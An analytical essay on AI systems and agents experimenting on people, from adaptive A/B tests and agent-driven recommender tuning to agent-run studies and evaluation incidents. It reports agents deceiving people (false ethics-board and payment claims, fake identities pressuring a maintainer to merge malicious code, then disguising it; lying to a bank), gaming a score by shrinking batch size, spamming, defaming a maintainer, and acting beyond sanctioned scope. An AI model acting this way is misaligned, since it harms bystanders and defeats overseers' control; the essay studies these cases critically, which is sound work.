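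Computer scientists say an algorithm is "exploiting" when it uses the option that looks best, and "exploring" when it tries another one to learn more. The app is exploring when it sends the 170 people a message that is probably worse, based on its own data. Most of the benefit from the results goes to people who arrive later.

A fixed 50–50 test would have given B to 500 of the 1,000, so the adaptive test is better for users on average. At the start of a fixed test, though, nobody has a reason to prefer either message. Results can change that, so many clinical trials have a committee that reviews interim results and can stop the trial. The adaptive algorithm also uses interim results, but it sends the worse message to fewer people instead of stopping it entirely. A patient can agree to that arrangement when she joins a trial, but an app user can't agree to it if she doesn't know about it.

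The burden of exploring may also fall repeatedly on the same people. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, reports a theoretical result that one subgroup can bear an unfair share of this burden. That share can grow when the algorithm learns from the subgroup and the majority together, although the algorithm then learns faster overall. The survey also reports conditions under which simple algorithms need not explore, so every user can get the option that looks best. It could therefore be reasonable to require a company to explain why it needs to explore.

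Meta has used such a system against automated data collection on Instagram and Facebook. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses whether to leave a suspicious account alone, show it a puzzle, ask for a code sent by text message, or block it. The algorithm has to keep trying different responses because abusers adapt. In live experiments, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules, without worsening the measures of ordinary use that Meta tracked. Some of the accounts it challenges belong to innocent people, who help train it without knowing.

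In all these cases, people wrote the options and the algorithm decided only who got which one. Newer systems use language models to write the options too.

### YouTube's two agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe how two AI agents at Google improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube. Both use Google's Gemini language models. The process has eight steps:

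1. An engineer gives the offline agent a research idea.
2. The offline agent, which wakes every five minutes, proposes changes to the ranking model's code.
3. It trains a model with each change and scores the model on records of what users did in the past.
4. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates and picks the most promising ones for live tests.
5. It trains the chosen models on current data and assigns live users to them.
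6. It collects the results and writes them into a shared journal, which both agents use for their next proposals.
7. It ends the test of any candidate that has dropped out of the top group.
8. An engineer reviews the results.

Some proposals are purely technical, such as a faster way to train the model. Others change the reward, the rule that defines success for the ranking model. To find a new reward, the offline agent searches logs of user behaviour for patterns. In one example, it hypothesised that videos people share also get longer viewing times. The agent then rewrites the rule and checks how well the resulting model predicts something the company wants, such as long viewing.

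One reward that went live added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. A model that learns from the new reward will favour different videos, so this kind of change affects how people spend their time much more than a new button colour would. People still chose the business metrics the company used to judge the result, but within those metrics the agent rewrote part of the model's objective.

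The system had no offline test for another set of changes, so it could evaluate them only on live viewers. The online agent adjusted four numerical settings of the reward by trying values on live traffic. It found a good combination within two weeks, after engineers had failed to find one in several months.

The guardrails are part of the online agent's written instructions. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the agent is told to keep one metric from rising by more than 1%. A language model could overlook or misjudge this instruction, and the paper describes no separate program that would stop a test when a metric crosses its limit, though YouTube may well have one. Without such a program, a bad test could last until the agent's next daily run, or longer if the agent still ranked the candidate highly.

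The example's 1% limit is also loose compared with the gains. On the paper's main surface, seven changes moved a YouTube-wide metric by between −0.02% and +0.06%, and four of the results were significantly positive. A metric specific to that surface rose by 0.06% to 0.21%. On a second surface, one change raised the local metric by 1.10%. If real limits are similar to the example's, a change could worsen a protected metric by more than ten times as much as it improved the main one.

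Such gains are normal for a mature product. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' changes with the company's other launches on the same surface over the previous six months. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of those launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one.

The paper does not report how many viewers took part, but the precision of its results allows a rough estimate. The result for one change has a margin of error of ±0.03%. If the standard deviation of viewers' scores on the metric is about equal to their average, that margin requires about 85 million people in each group. Companies can reduce this number several times over by correcting for people's earlier behaviour, so a safer guess is that each group had millions of viewers.

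The agents also run more experiments than engineers did. According to the paper, engineers ran roughly one to ten a week, and the agents run about a hundred. These figures are orders of magnitude and do not separate live tests from offline ones. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months, so price will not limit the number of proposals. An ethics board that met monthly could not read hundreds of proposals, and at most could review the range of changes the agents are allowed to make.

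### Kuaishou's shopping recommendations

*A/B Agent* describes an AI agent deployed live in the short-video shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese company. The agent searches a library of past experiments for ones that resemble the new task, then writes a strategy with exact settings. Each strategy changes which products people see and in what order. Several AI judges score the strategy before it goes live.

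The strategies then go through automatic checks and a human review, in which experts look only for risks to the system. *A/B Agent* states that the experts neither modify the strategies nor intervene in judgements about benefit. An engineer can therefore stop a strategy that might crash the servers, but it is not her role to ask whether it would be good for shoppers.

Each round used 10% of live traffic for the new strategy and another 10% for a control group. After each round, the agent compared the results with those of earlier versions and wrote the next version. The table shows the change in each metric, with the 95% confidence interval for the main one. The last four columns are the guardrail metrics.

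| Strategy | Time | Sales value | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Sales, whole platform | Orders, whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.12% (−3.38 to 5.62) | −0.07% | −1.25% | −0.36% | +0.05% |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.57% (0.20 to 4.93) | −0.03% | −1.14% | −0.12% | −0.09% |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.90% (0.38 to 5.43) | +0.09% | −0.11% | +0.64% | +0.18% |
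| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.25% (1.41 to 5.10) | +0.02% | +0.29% | +0.31% | +0.03% |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) | +0.08% | +0.81% | +0.19% | +0.29% |
| Human experts | 14 days | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | −0.09% | −0.64% | +0.40% | +0.03% |

The agent's final strategy raised sales value by 4.829%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's evidence that the agent outperformed the experts is weaker. Its final result was 2.15 percentage points higher than theirs, but the standard error of that difference, estimated from the reported intervals, is about 1.9 points, so the agent may have done no better. It did finish faster, taking 8 days and five rounds, while the experts took 14 days and ten rounds.

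The paper also reports gains on all four guardrail metrics in the last round, but the intervals for those gains all include zero, as do the intervals for the losses in the first two rounds. The data therefore do not show that the early strategies harmed the guardrail metrics or that the last one improved them.

All four guardrails measure the company's interests. Watch time and live-stream sales are included because a strategy that sells more through short videos might take business from other parts of the app. None counts returned goods, complaints, or purchases that people later regret.

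### What the utility formula leaves out

To compare strategies, the agent gives each a single score, which the paper calls its utility. In words:

utility = Σ (weight × confidence × change in core metric) − λ × Σ (weight × confidence × loss on guardrail metric)

The Σ sums over all metrics of that kind. "Confidence" is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks uncertain results. A guardrail metric that improves counts as a loss of zero, so the agent gets no credit for it. The penalty factor λ (lambda) sets how much guardrail losses matter compared with core gains.

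Suppose a strategy raises sales by 4% with confidence 0.9 and reduces watch time by 1% with confidence 0.8. If both weights are 1 and λ is 2, the score is

(4 × 0.9) − 2 × (1 × 0.8) = 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0.

The score is positive, so the gain outweighs the loss. Guardrails are not strict limits in this formula, because a large enough gain can offset any loss. However, *A/B Agent* also describes them as hard constraints when the AI judges assess a strategy before its launch, and lists them among the reasons for ending a series of tests. It does not publish the weights or λ, which strongly affect the score. With weights of 1 and full confidence, the strategy from round 2 would score about −0.2 if λ were 2 and +1.2 if λ were 1.

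The confidence factor discounts uncertain harms in the same way as uncertain gains. If the company were less sure that the 1% loss in the example was real and lowered the confidence from 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty would drop from 1.6 to 0.4 and the score would rise to 3.2. A cautious reviewer would often respond to the same uncertainty by asking for more data before going on. Serious harms tend to be rare, so a test of a day or two will usually measure them imprecisely, and the formula will discount them most.

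A harm that no metric records counts as zero in the score. If the strategy also leads one shopper in a thousand to spend money needed for rent, a company that doesn't measure hardship still scores the strategy at 2.0. These shoppers' purchases even raise the score slightly, because they count toward the rise in sales.

Something similar happened, on a smaller scale, in Meta's system against data collection. Wilson and colleagues report that the company saw signs that the algorithm was too strict with people who used the mobile website. Engineers added a metric for this, and the number of users leaving fell by 68%. The algorithm could have been less strict from the start, but nothing in its objective favored this, and it improved only after a person noticed the problem by other means.

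### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that flattered users. It praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the model passed its checks. The company had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Automatic evaluations on fixed questions looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

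Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. But the company had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it launched the model because the numbers were positive. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

People ran these tests and chose to launch, so the case is not evidence about autonomous experimenters, but it does show that a live test can record a harm as a benefit. A user who enjoys being told that she is right will rate a flattering answer well and may come back sooner, so flattery improved the metrics. Adding participants would only have made the measurement of the wrong quantity more precise.

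An automated system would probably have made the same mistake, and more readily. OpenAI's managers knew the testers were uneasy and could have acted on it, whereas Kuaishou's formula has no term for such concerns.

OpenAI later promised to block a launch because of qualitative warnings, even if the A/B tests look good. It also said it would sometimes add an early testing phase for users who choose to join, so it would ask people first for at least those tests.

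### Where a person must still approve

Three other recent systems let AI agents do much of the same engineering work. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese games company NetEase whose agents work on recommendations in a community app for players. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Google, and *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes one at Meta that improves search suggestions. In all three, the agents invent changes, write the code and test it on past data without asking a person each time. The systems differ in who decides whether live users get the result.

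| System | Who admits a change to a live test | Who approves a full launch |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents (Wang and colleagues) | The online agent | Engineers review the results |
| Kuaishou (*A/B Agent*) | Automatic checks, then experts who look for system risks | Not stated |
| NetEase (Zhang and colleagues) | Engineers | An internal meeting called Launch Review |
| Google (Pan and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated |
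| Meta (Li and colleagues) | Engineers, who also run the test | Engineers |

YouTube's system is the only one of the five in which an AI agent clearly decides by itself to expose users to a change. At NetEase and Meta, the agents work only offline. Meta's agents tried 1,097 changes in 31 days and kept 325, but users encountered only one new model, in a single ordinary A/B test. That model combined the changes still in use at the end.

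The difference between offline and live tests matters more than how capable the agents are. An offline experiment on past data may raise privacy questions, but it doesn't affect what the people in the data experience. If a company lets its agents experiment freely offline but has a person approve each live test, it keeps most of the gain in speed, and someone knows what each test will change for users before it runs.

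Human review also catches changes that help nobody, which an agent may make if it can only see a score. In one of Google's sessions, the agents cut the model's batch size from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. The model had to pick the right item from its batch, so a smaller batch made the test easier and raised the score. People noticed and reversed the change. Zhang and colleagues call a slower version of this problem the "KEEP ratchet". When an agent accepts a change because of a lucky result, later experiments build on that change, and the record shows steady progress that nobody can reproduce.

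NetEase addresses this by taking certain decisions away from the language model. Ordinary programs extract the metrics and enforce the guardrails, and a candidate that breaks a protected limit fails however well it scores otherwise. This is stricter than an instruction in a prompt or a penalty in a scoring formula. However, it applies to the offline stage, and the long-term goal is to extend the automation through live tests and launches, so the need for engineers' approval may be temporary.

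An engineer's approval does not mean that anyone has considered the users' welfare either. Meta's new model increased searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points), but it also made the page appear more slowly, which worsened a guardrail metric. The engineers knew this and launched the model anyway, accepting a slower page on the users' behalf in exchange for more engagement. Li and colleagues report this openly and add that the agent would not have pointed out the trade-off on its own. A slightly slower page is a minor drawback, but a reviewer with the same priorities could accept a more serious one.

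### Consent and ethics review in the papers

The papers on YouTube's agents, A/B Agent and RecEvolve mention neither users' consent nor review by an ethics board. Wang and colleagues come closest, predicting that engineers will in future focus on matters such as guardrails and "ethical constraints", but they describe no such constraints in the current system.

Li and colleagues address the point because they filled in a standard checklist from the NeurIPS conference. They answer that the question about review boards does not apply because the work "was not classified as human-subjects research", but they do not say who classified it or on what grounds. In response to a question about wider effects, they admit that the paper gives no concrete account of risks such as badly specified rewards, unsafe changes or different effects on different users.

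The silence does not show that anybody broke a rule, because a private company's test of its own product normally falls outside the Common Rule. Papers about recommendation systems seldom discuss the matter, whether or not an AI is involved, which is consistent with the low reporting rates McKee found at AI conferences.

Even so, the label "not research" describes these papers less well than it describes a routine product test. *MLE Agents* opens with a hypothesis, examines questions including whether the agent's improvements carry over to live users, and presents its conclusions as lessons for the whole field. The study was meant to produce general knowledge about AI agents and used people's behaviour to measure the agents' performance, so a lawyer could argue that the users were not its subjects. Users would probably find that distinction hard to understand, because the company changed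 what they saw in order to record how they reacted.

Consent would also be harder to obtain for YouTube's tests than for Meta's. Meta could have described its new search model to users before the test, because the model already existed, whereas YouTube's agents keep inventing new changes to test.

### The companies' case for live testing

The companies have good reasons to test on live users. The best one is that results on past data don't reliably predict how live users will respond. Meta's first agents tried to better predict clicks on past searches. Li and colleagues found that this mostly rewarded easy predictions, such as clicks by people looking for a page they already knew, and that better scores did not reliably carry over to live users. Google's agents often improved every offline metric, but live tests then showed trade-offs between them. A company that relied on offline evidence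 alone would launch more bad changes to all its users.

This is a version of Meyer's defence of corporate experiments, and automation strengthens it in one way, because agents can monitor many tests at once and react quickly. Wilson and colleagues describe a bug that changed how one of their system's responses worked. The algorithm detected the worse results and stopped using that response without an engineer's intervention. A fixed set of rules would have kept using it until somebody found the bug.

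Fiez, Nassif and colleagues report in *Best of three worlds*, drawing on their work in digital marketing, that companies increasingly use adaptive tests to run more experiments or spend less on each. They warn that these methods are poorly understood when conditions change over time. For example, if an algorithm happens to show one message more often at the weekend, when people buy more anyway, that message will look more effective than it is.

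Live tests may also benefit the public. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) argue in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that experiments on the platforms themselves give the most reliable answers to questions such as whether recommendation systems harm mental health or make politics more divisive. Banning live tests would make those questions much harder to answer.

But that argument supports experiments that measure mental health or division, and none of the five papers reports one. It also supports publishing their results. Thorburn and colleagues note that, for now, only platform employees and occasional academic partners can run such tests.

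### Whether users are better off

All the live results described here come solely from the systems' developers. Their figures are probably honest, since several of the papers report failures and costs that readers could not have discovered otherwise. But the developers wrote the papers to show that a system works, and chose what to include accordingly.

It is unclear what the reported metrics mean. Wang and colleagues do not name the two business metrics that their agents improved. Pan and colleagues report a 3.77% rise in "user satisfaction" without explaining how Google measured it. The figure is decent evidence that users liked the change if Google asked them, but it may measure only engagement if Google computed it from clicks and viewing time. Meta's users searched more, which could mean that search had become more useful or that they needed more attempts to find something.

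The papers also contain little information about failed tests. Readers learn that seven changes on one YouTube surface had small and mostly good effects, but not how many other candidates reached live users, how much worse those were, or how long they ran. Exploration is most likely to have harmed the people in the failed tests. Even in a successful test, the average can hide harm to a minority, as in the Facebook study, and none of the papers breaks down its live results by type of user.

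The tests were also short. Kuaishou's rounds lasted one or two days, and Meta's test ran for about a week. That is long enough to see whether people click or buy, but not whether they sleep worse, regret their purchases or come to distrust the app.

In *The Experimental Hand*, outside researchers Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran followed one of the world's largest online labour platforms over time. They found that it moved through three ways of experimenting, which they call explicit, concealed and unbounded, and that these changed how much control workers had over their own work in unexpected ways. A platform could have run all of these experiments without recording that effect, because an A/B test doesn't measure workers' sense of control unless someone decides to ask about it.

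## AI agents that recruited or contacted people themselves

A platform's testing system can experiment on the platform's existing users, but an AI agent working elsewhere must first recruit volunteers or write to strangers. In two demonstrations in 2025, people asked agents to run a study on human participants. In several incidents reported in 2026, agents contacted people who had not volunteered.

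In these cases, the agent may be experimenting on people, or its operator may be experimenting on the agent by giving it access to people. An operator who gives an agent an email account to see what it will do is studying the agent, but the people it emails become part of the experiment without knowing it.

### A psychology study designed by agents

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe an AI system that takes a psychology study from the first idea to a finished manuscript. It belongs to Explore Science, a company in Brisbane that employs several of the researchers. A "master" agent gives work to specialised agents, which can create further agents to help them:

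1. An idea agent proposes hypotheses, has the literature searched for similar work and picks the best idea in a tournament.
2. A method agent designs the study, calculates how many participants it needs and has a pre-registration plan written.
3. An implementation agent sets the required age, eyesight and number of participants. Code written by another agent then creates a draft study on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.
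4. Once the data are in, other agents clean and analyse them.
5. A further agent decides whether the results call for another experiment.
6. The remaining agents draw the figures, write the paper and review it.

Each participant did a visual memory task and a mental rotation task, then answered a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are. The first study, which recruited 288 people and got usable data from 277, found no correlation between how precise people's visual memory is and how well they rotate shapes in their heads.

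The paper presents three studies, but the system collected data only once. The other two studies tested their own hypotheses using the same participants' answers, so no one else had to take part. However, the third study needed 566 participants by its own calculation, about twice as many as it had.

A study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114 in computing, plus about $4,500 to pay the participants, or roughly $16 each. Pay is now the main expense in such a study, and an agent that experiments on strangers by email doesn't have to pay them.

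### What people controlled in that study

People made most of the decisions that affected the participants. They chose the two tasks and the questionnaire, all of which other researchers had already validated, and gave them to the agents as a finished web page that included the study information and consent form. Bellberry, an Australian human research ethics committee, approved the work. A person then checked the draft on Prolific and launched it, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout data collection.

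This guidance let the committee judge the risks without knowing the hypothesis, because participants would be remembering and rotating shapes whatever hypothesis the agents chose. Wehr and colleagues write that the guidance is optional, and that without it the idea agent picks its own field of research. A committee would then have little to assess until the agents had designed a study.

The manual launch was also "not technically necessary", according to the researchers. A single call to Prolific's software interface would have published the study, and AI would then have both designed and launched it. The system can also decide that a follow-up experiment is needed and return to the design stage, so without the manual step it could, in principle, keep recruiting people for one study after another.

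The paper outlines nine stages in the system, and none of them is an ethics review. The agents check whether an idea is new, feasible and scientifically sound, while the researchers and the committee set the ethical limits. The participants had consented. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can prepare a study for recruitment, but it doesn't show how they would treat participants without those limits.

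### The AI Village trial

The organisation AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies work together over long periods while anyone can watch. In 2025, AI Digest gave six models two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. Each model had its own computer with internet access and could post in a shared chat.

The agents decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. They planned 90 versions of the material (18 conditions in each of five scenarios) and calculated that they needed 126 participants, but they had no budget to pay them. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms, human experimenters and appointment times, and that a survey drafted by GPT-5 falsely promised payment and an ethics review board. GPT-5 never showed the survey to the other agents or to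 any participants.

The agents' materials also promised confidentiality, although the Village is public. Staff stepped in because they worried about misleading participants, and suggested a design without the false promises. The agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and added a warning that responses would be public, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a day-by-day account written by a language model, with a disclaimer about possible inaccuracies. It is unclear from either account whether anyone outside the project had already read the false promises.

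The agents had trouble recruiting people. Some lost their social media accounts, and others could not pass the tests that websites use to keep bots out. One agent emailed more than 25 professors at leading American universities and got almost no response. Most of the addresses in a larger email campaign were made up. The agents eventually collected 39 responses, partly through a post on Twitter.

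They then discovered that the survey did not assign people to different conditions. It asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition, but no agent had built the step that used the answer, so everyone got the same questions. Three agents had tested the survey beforehand without noticing the mistake, and one of them had then analysed the three agents' own answers and concluded that its sample was biased.

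This was not an experiment by the definition used for the café owner, because the agents treated everyone the same way. The 39 volunteers knew they were answering a survey, and it probably did them little harm. But the Nuremberg Code also requires an experiment to be likely to produce useful results, and these people gave their time to a study that could not answer its research question.

AI Digest was also running a test, to find out how well current models could do research. The professors who received unsolicited emails were bystanders in that test. An unwanted email is a very small burden, but the professors had no more say in being involved than the users in an A/B test.

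The agents later disagreed about such emails. In *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, Carrigan reposts an essay that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on day 323 of the Village project. In it, Claude mentions arguments about "whether AI agents should cold-email strangers" and advises anyone who sets up a similar project to state constraints precisely, for example "No unsolicited outreach" rather than "be respectful". An agent's essay is weak evidence of what rule the staff adopted, but the advice is sensible. An agent told to be respectful could easily decide that a polite email to a professor was allowed, whereas a ban on unsolicited outreach would have stopped the email and still allowed the post on Twitter.

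### Whether agents ask for consent or approval unprompted

The AI Village trial gives some indication of what models do about ethics when nobody mentions it. GPT-5 cited an ethics board in its survey, though it had none. Published consent forms usually name a review board, so a model that has learned from them can easily name one even when no review has taken place. Such a false claim may be worse than saying nothing, because it reassures participants who would otherwise be careful.

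Neither account of the trial reports that an agent asked the staff whether the study needed approval. But this was a single trial with models from 2025, and newer models may do better. The Explore Science demonstration doesn't show whether agents would raise consent or approval themselves, because people had already dealt with both.

A better test would give many models the same research task several times, without mentioning ethics, and intercept everything they tried to send. It could count how often a model asked for consent or approval before first contacting a participant, and how often it claimed an approval that did not exist. The test should also include operators who lie to the model, as the Zurich researchers did about consent in their prompt.

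### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

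In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the people who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also wrote to other people directly. AISI's investigation has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of this.

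Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents in other runs acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had also not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It is unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it believed that it was in a fictional test.

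In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried about the models. He says similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which have been unable to remove it despite enormous financial incentives to do so. The two views are compatible. Mitchell is right that AISI chose the task and the conditions, but AISI did not ask for fake identities, and anyone who gives an agent a hard task needs to know that the agent may invent them.

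### Bystanders as subjects of an AI evaluation

The agent tried a tactic on the maintainer, met resistance and changed its approach, as a con artist would. Its goal was to get its code approved, and anything it learned about the maintainer was a means to that end, so it would be misleading to call this an experiment. A consent form would also be the wrong remedy, because it would invite the people the agent approached to take part in a deception they needed protection from.

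AISI, however, was running a systematic test to produce knowledge. It wanted to learn about the models, but its findings also included how outsiders reacted. AISI reports that the maintainer caught the malicious code, that a member of the public opened it safely in an isolated environment, and that such caution prevented worse outcomes. These people were unwitting subjects in the ordinary sense, though by accident. They were arguably not human subjects under the American definition, because AISI wanted information about the models, but that definition does not bind a British institute anyway.

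AISI has experience running studies on people. A board at the institute helped approve the persuasion experiments described earlier, with debate champions and canvassers, and every participant consented. But a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, unlike a persuasion study, appears to involve only software. An institution that asks whether such a test has human participants will get the answer "no" and may never ask whom the agent could reach.

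AISI drew three lessons from the incident: control internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they run, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond what it was assigned to do. These measures would probably protect bystanders better than a consent procedure could, though none of them is an ethics review. AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A review board could have made the same mistake if it had approved the written plan without asking which model would carry it out.

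The agents' unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it, but had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, and Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by mistake.

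AISI then did something similar to debriefing. It worked with GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. AISI could do this because it had records of every run. It also announced plans to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident.

Researchers can study AI deception without involving bystanders. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists and a Harvard researcher used chatbots to plan an email campaign for a fake charity, then tested it on 108 elderly volunteers.

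### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. After he rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a written attack on him. He told the story on the Hard Fork podcast episode *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026), whose summary calls the agent's conduct retaliation and defamation.

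A single attack after a refusal is not an experiment by the agent, since it involves no comparison and no evident attempt to learn anything. Whether Shambaugh was a subject in an experiment by the operator depends on the operator's aim. If the operator only wanted to contribute code, the attack was a harmful side effect of a badly supervised agent. If the operator released the agent to see how maintainers would respond, the operator was running a test on maintainers and the agent delivered the treatment.

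Shambaugh's experience would have been the same either way. An operator who defended such a project as a "social experiment" would also make matters worse by admitting that they intended to learn from people's reactions, since the same intention is why researchers ask for consent.

### Agents that write to researchers

Other agents have written to well-known people without attacking them. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces two emails whose senders describe themselves as autonomous AI agents. He calls the emails "vaguely coherent". Nothing in them proves that agents wrote them without human help, so the details below are the senders' claims.

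The first sender wrote that its operator had given it $4.75, a server and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. One of its three rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Receiving servers had accepted six of the seven emails it sent, and it complained that websites block bots that declare themselves just as they block those that don't. If the account is true, the operator was testing what an agent can do with a little money, and everyone it wrote to was a bystander in that test. The honesty rule would have given some protection, but only to recipients who suspected they were dealing with an AI and asked.

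The second sender presented "a small piece of field research", for which it had read the public sign-up forms of a network of discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight had put an instruction in the form to catch bots. This comes close to an agent doing research on its own initiative, but the sender studied documents rather than people. It said it had not applied to join any of the sites, because pretending that the questions were meant for it would be "the exact behaviour the question exists to catch". It also withheld the name of one site that used a trap which would stop working if people knew about it.

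If an agent really made those choices, it showed more restraint than the agents in the AI Village, but an email written to impress an expert is weak evidence of how its sender behaves. Reading forms also required nobody's cooperation, so it tested the agent's restraint much less than a study of how moderators respond to different applications would have.

Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* describes three more emails, drawing partly on a report in The New York Times. An agent calling itself "Isabella Cognita" wrote to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on whether language models report conscious experience, and volunteered as a subject by offering its own perspective for his research. Another agent wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin about his work on AI minds, and a third asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for money to keep itself running.

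The email to Ord was an attempt at persuasion. It would have been part of an experiment if the agent had sent different versions to Ord and somebody else and compared the donations. Nothing in the report suggests that it did, but Ord could not have told from his own copy, because recognizing an experiment requires comparing many of the agent's messages.

### The refund test that reached no one

In October 2026, news reports described AI assistants bombarding a British politician with emails about a train ticket, but the emails were part of a test and no politician received them. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* claims at the top that six models "spam politicians". In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Matilda Glynn-Henley explains that the test intercepted all outgoing emails and web forms, and that a language model wrote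 the replies. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), also states that no real people or organisations received the messages.

The fictional user had missed the deadline for a £350 refund by a week. She told her assistant to "try everything possible" and was then unavailable for the rest of the test, which could last up to 12 simulated weeks. All six assistants asked her bank to reverse the payment, and none got the money back. They behaved very differently:

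| Assistant | What it did |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to an MP's office |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely blamed it for the late claim |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Invented reasons why the user could not complete the bank's identity checks |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Wrote every week for 12 weeks and threatened court proceedings |
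| GPT-6 Astra | Questioned the rail regulator and sent 14 messages to free legal clinics |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sent eight messages in 12 weeks |

Gemini's exchange with the bank comes closest to behavioural probing. Each time the bank offered another way to confirm the user's identity, Gemini gave a new excuse, first that she was abroad and then that she was somewhere remote without a phone signal. This was repeated lying rather than an experiment, because Gemini was trying to get past the check and had no comparison group. An observer could still learn from it which excuses a bank accepts.

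The operator was running a test, but it involved no bystanders. The only real people connected to it were those whose emails, with identifying details removed, made up part of the user's inbox. The agents could read the live web, which kept the task realistic, but nothing they wrote left the simulation. AISI could not have copied this arrangement exactly because its agents needed to download tools, but it is now building finer controls on what its agents can do online.

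Using simulated people made the test safer, but they may not behave like real ones. They answered quickly, which may have encouraged the agents to write more, and a real MP's office might have ignored the second email or blocked the sender. The system also prompted agents to continue after they had finished a stretch of work. TechRadar reports that Gemini recognised the test after an error in a web form, which may have changed its behaviour from then on. Each assistant attempted the task only once, so the results aren't enough to rank them. However, Opus received the same instruction as the others and sent only eight emails, so the instruction did not force an assistant to send hundreds.

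### Why incident reports do not give a frequency

The AISI case, a single confirmed incident, shows that an agent can deceive strangers without being told to. Estimating how often this happens also requires knowing how many times it could have happened but did not. A news story about three incidents would read the same whether they occurred among 300 agents (1%) or 3 million (one in a million).

AISI's report gives the number of runs. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

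| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's misconduct therefore made the next agent's more likely, so the true uncertainty for Mythos 5 is larger than the 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%, which assumes independent runs. The zero in the last row is only weakly reassuring. A model that misbehaved in 7% of runs would still have about a 4% chance of completing 44 runs without an incident, and the five models averaged fewer than nine runs each.

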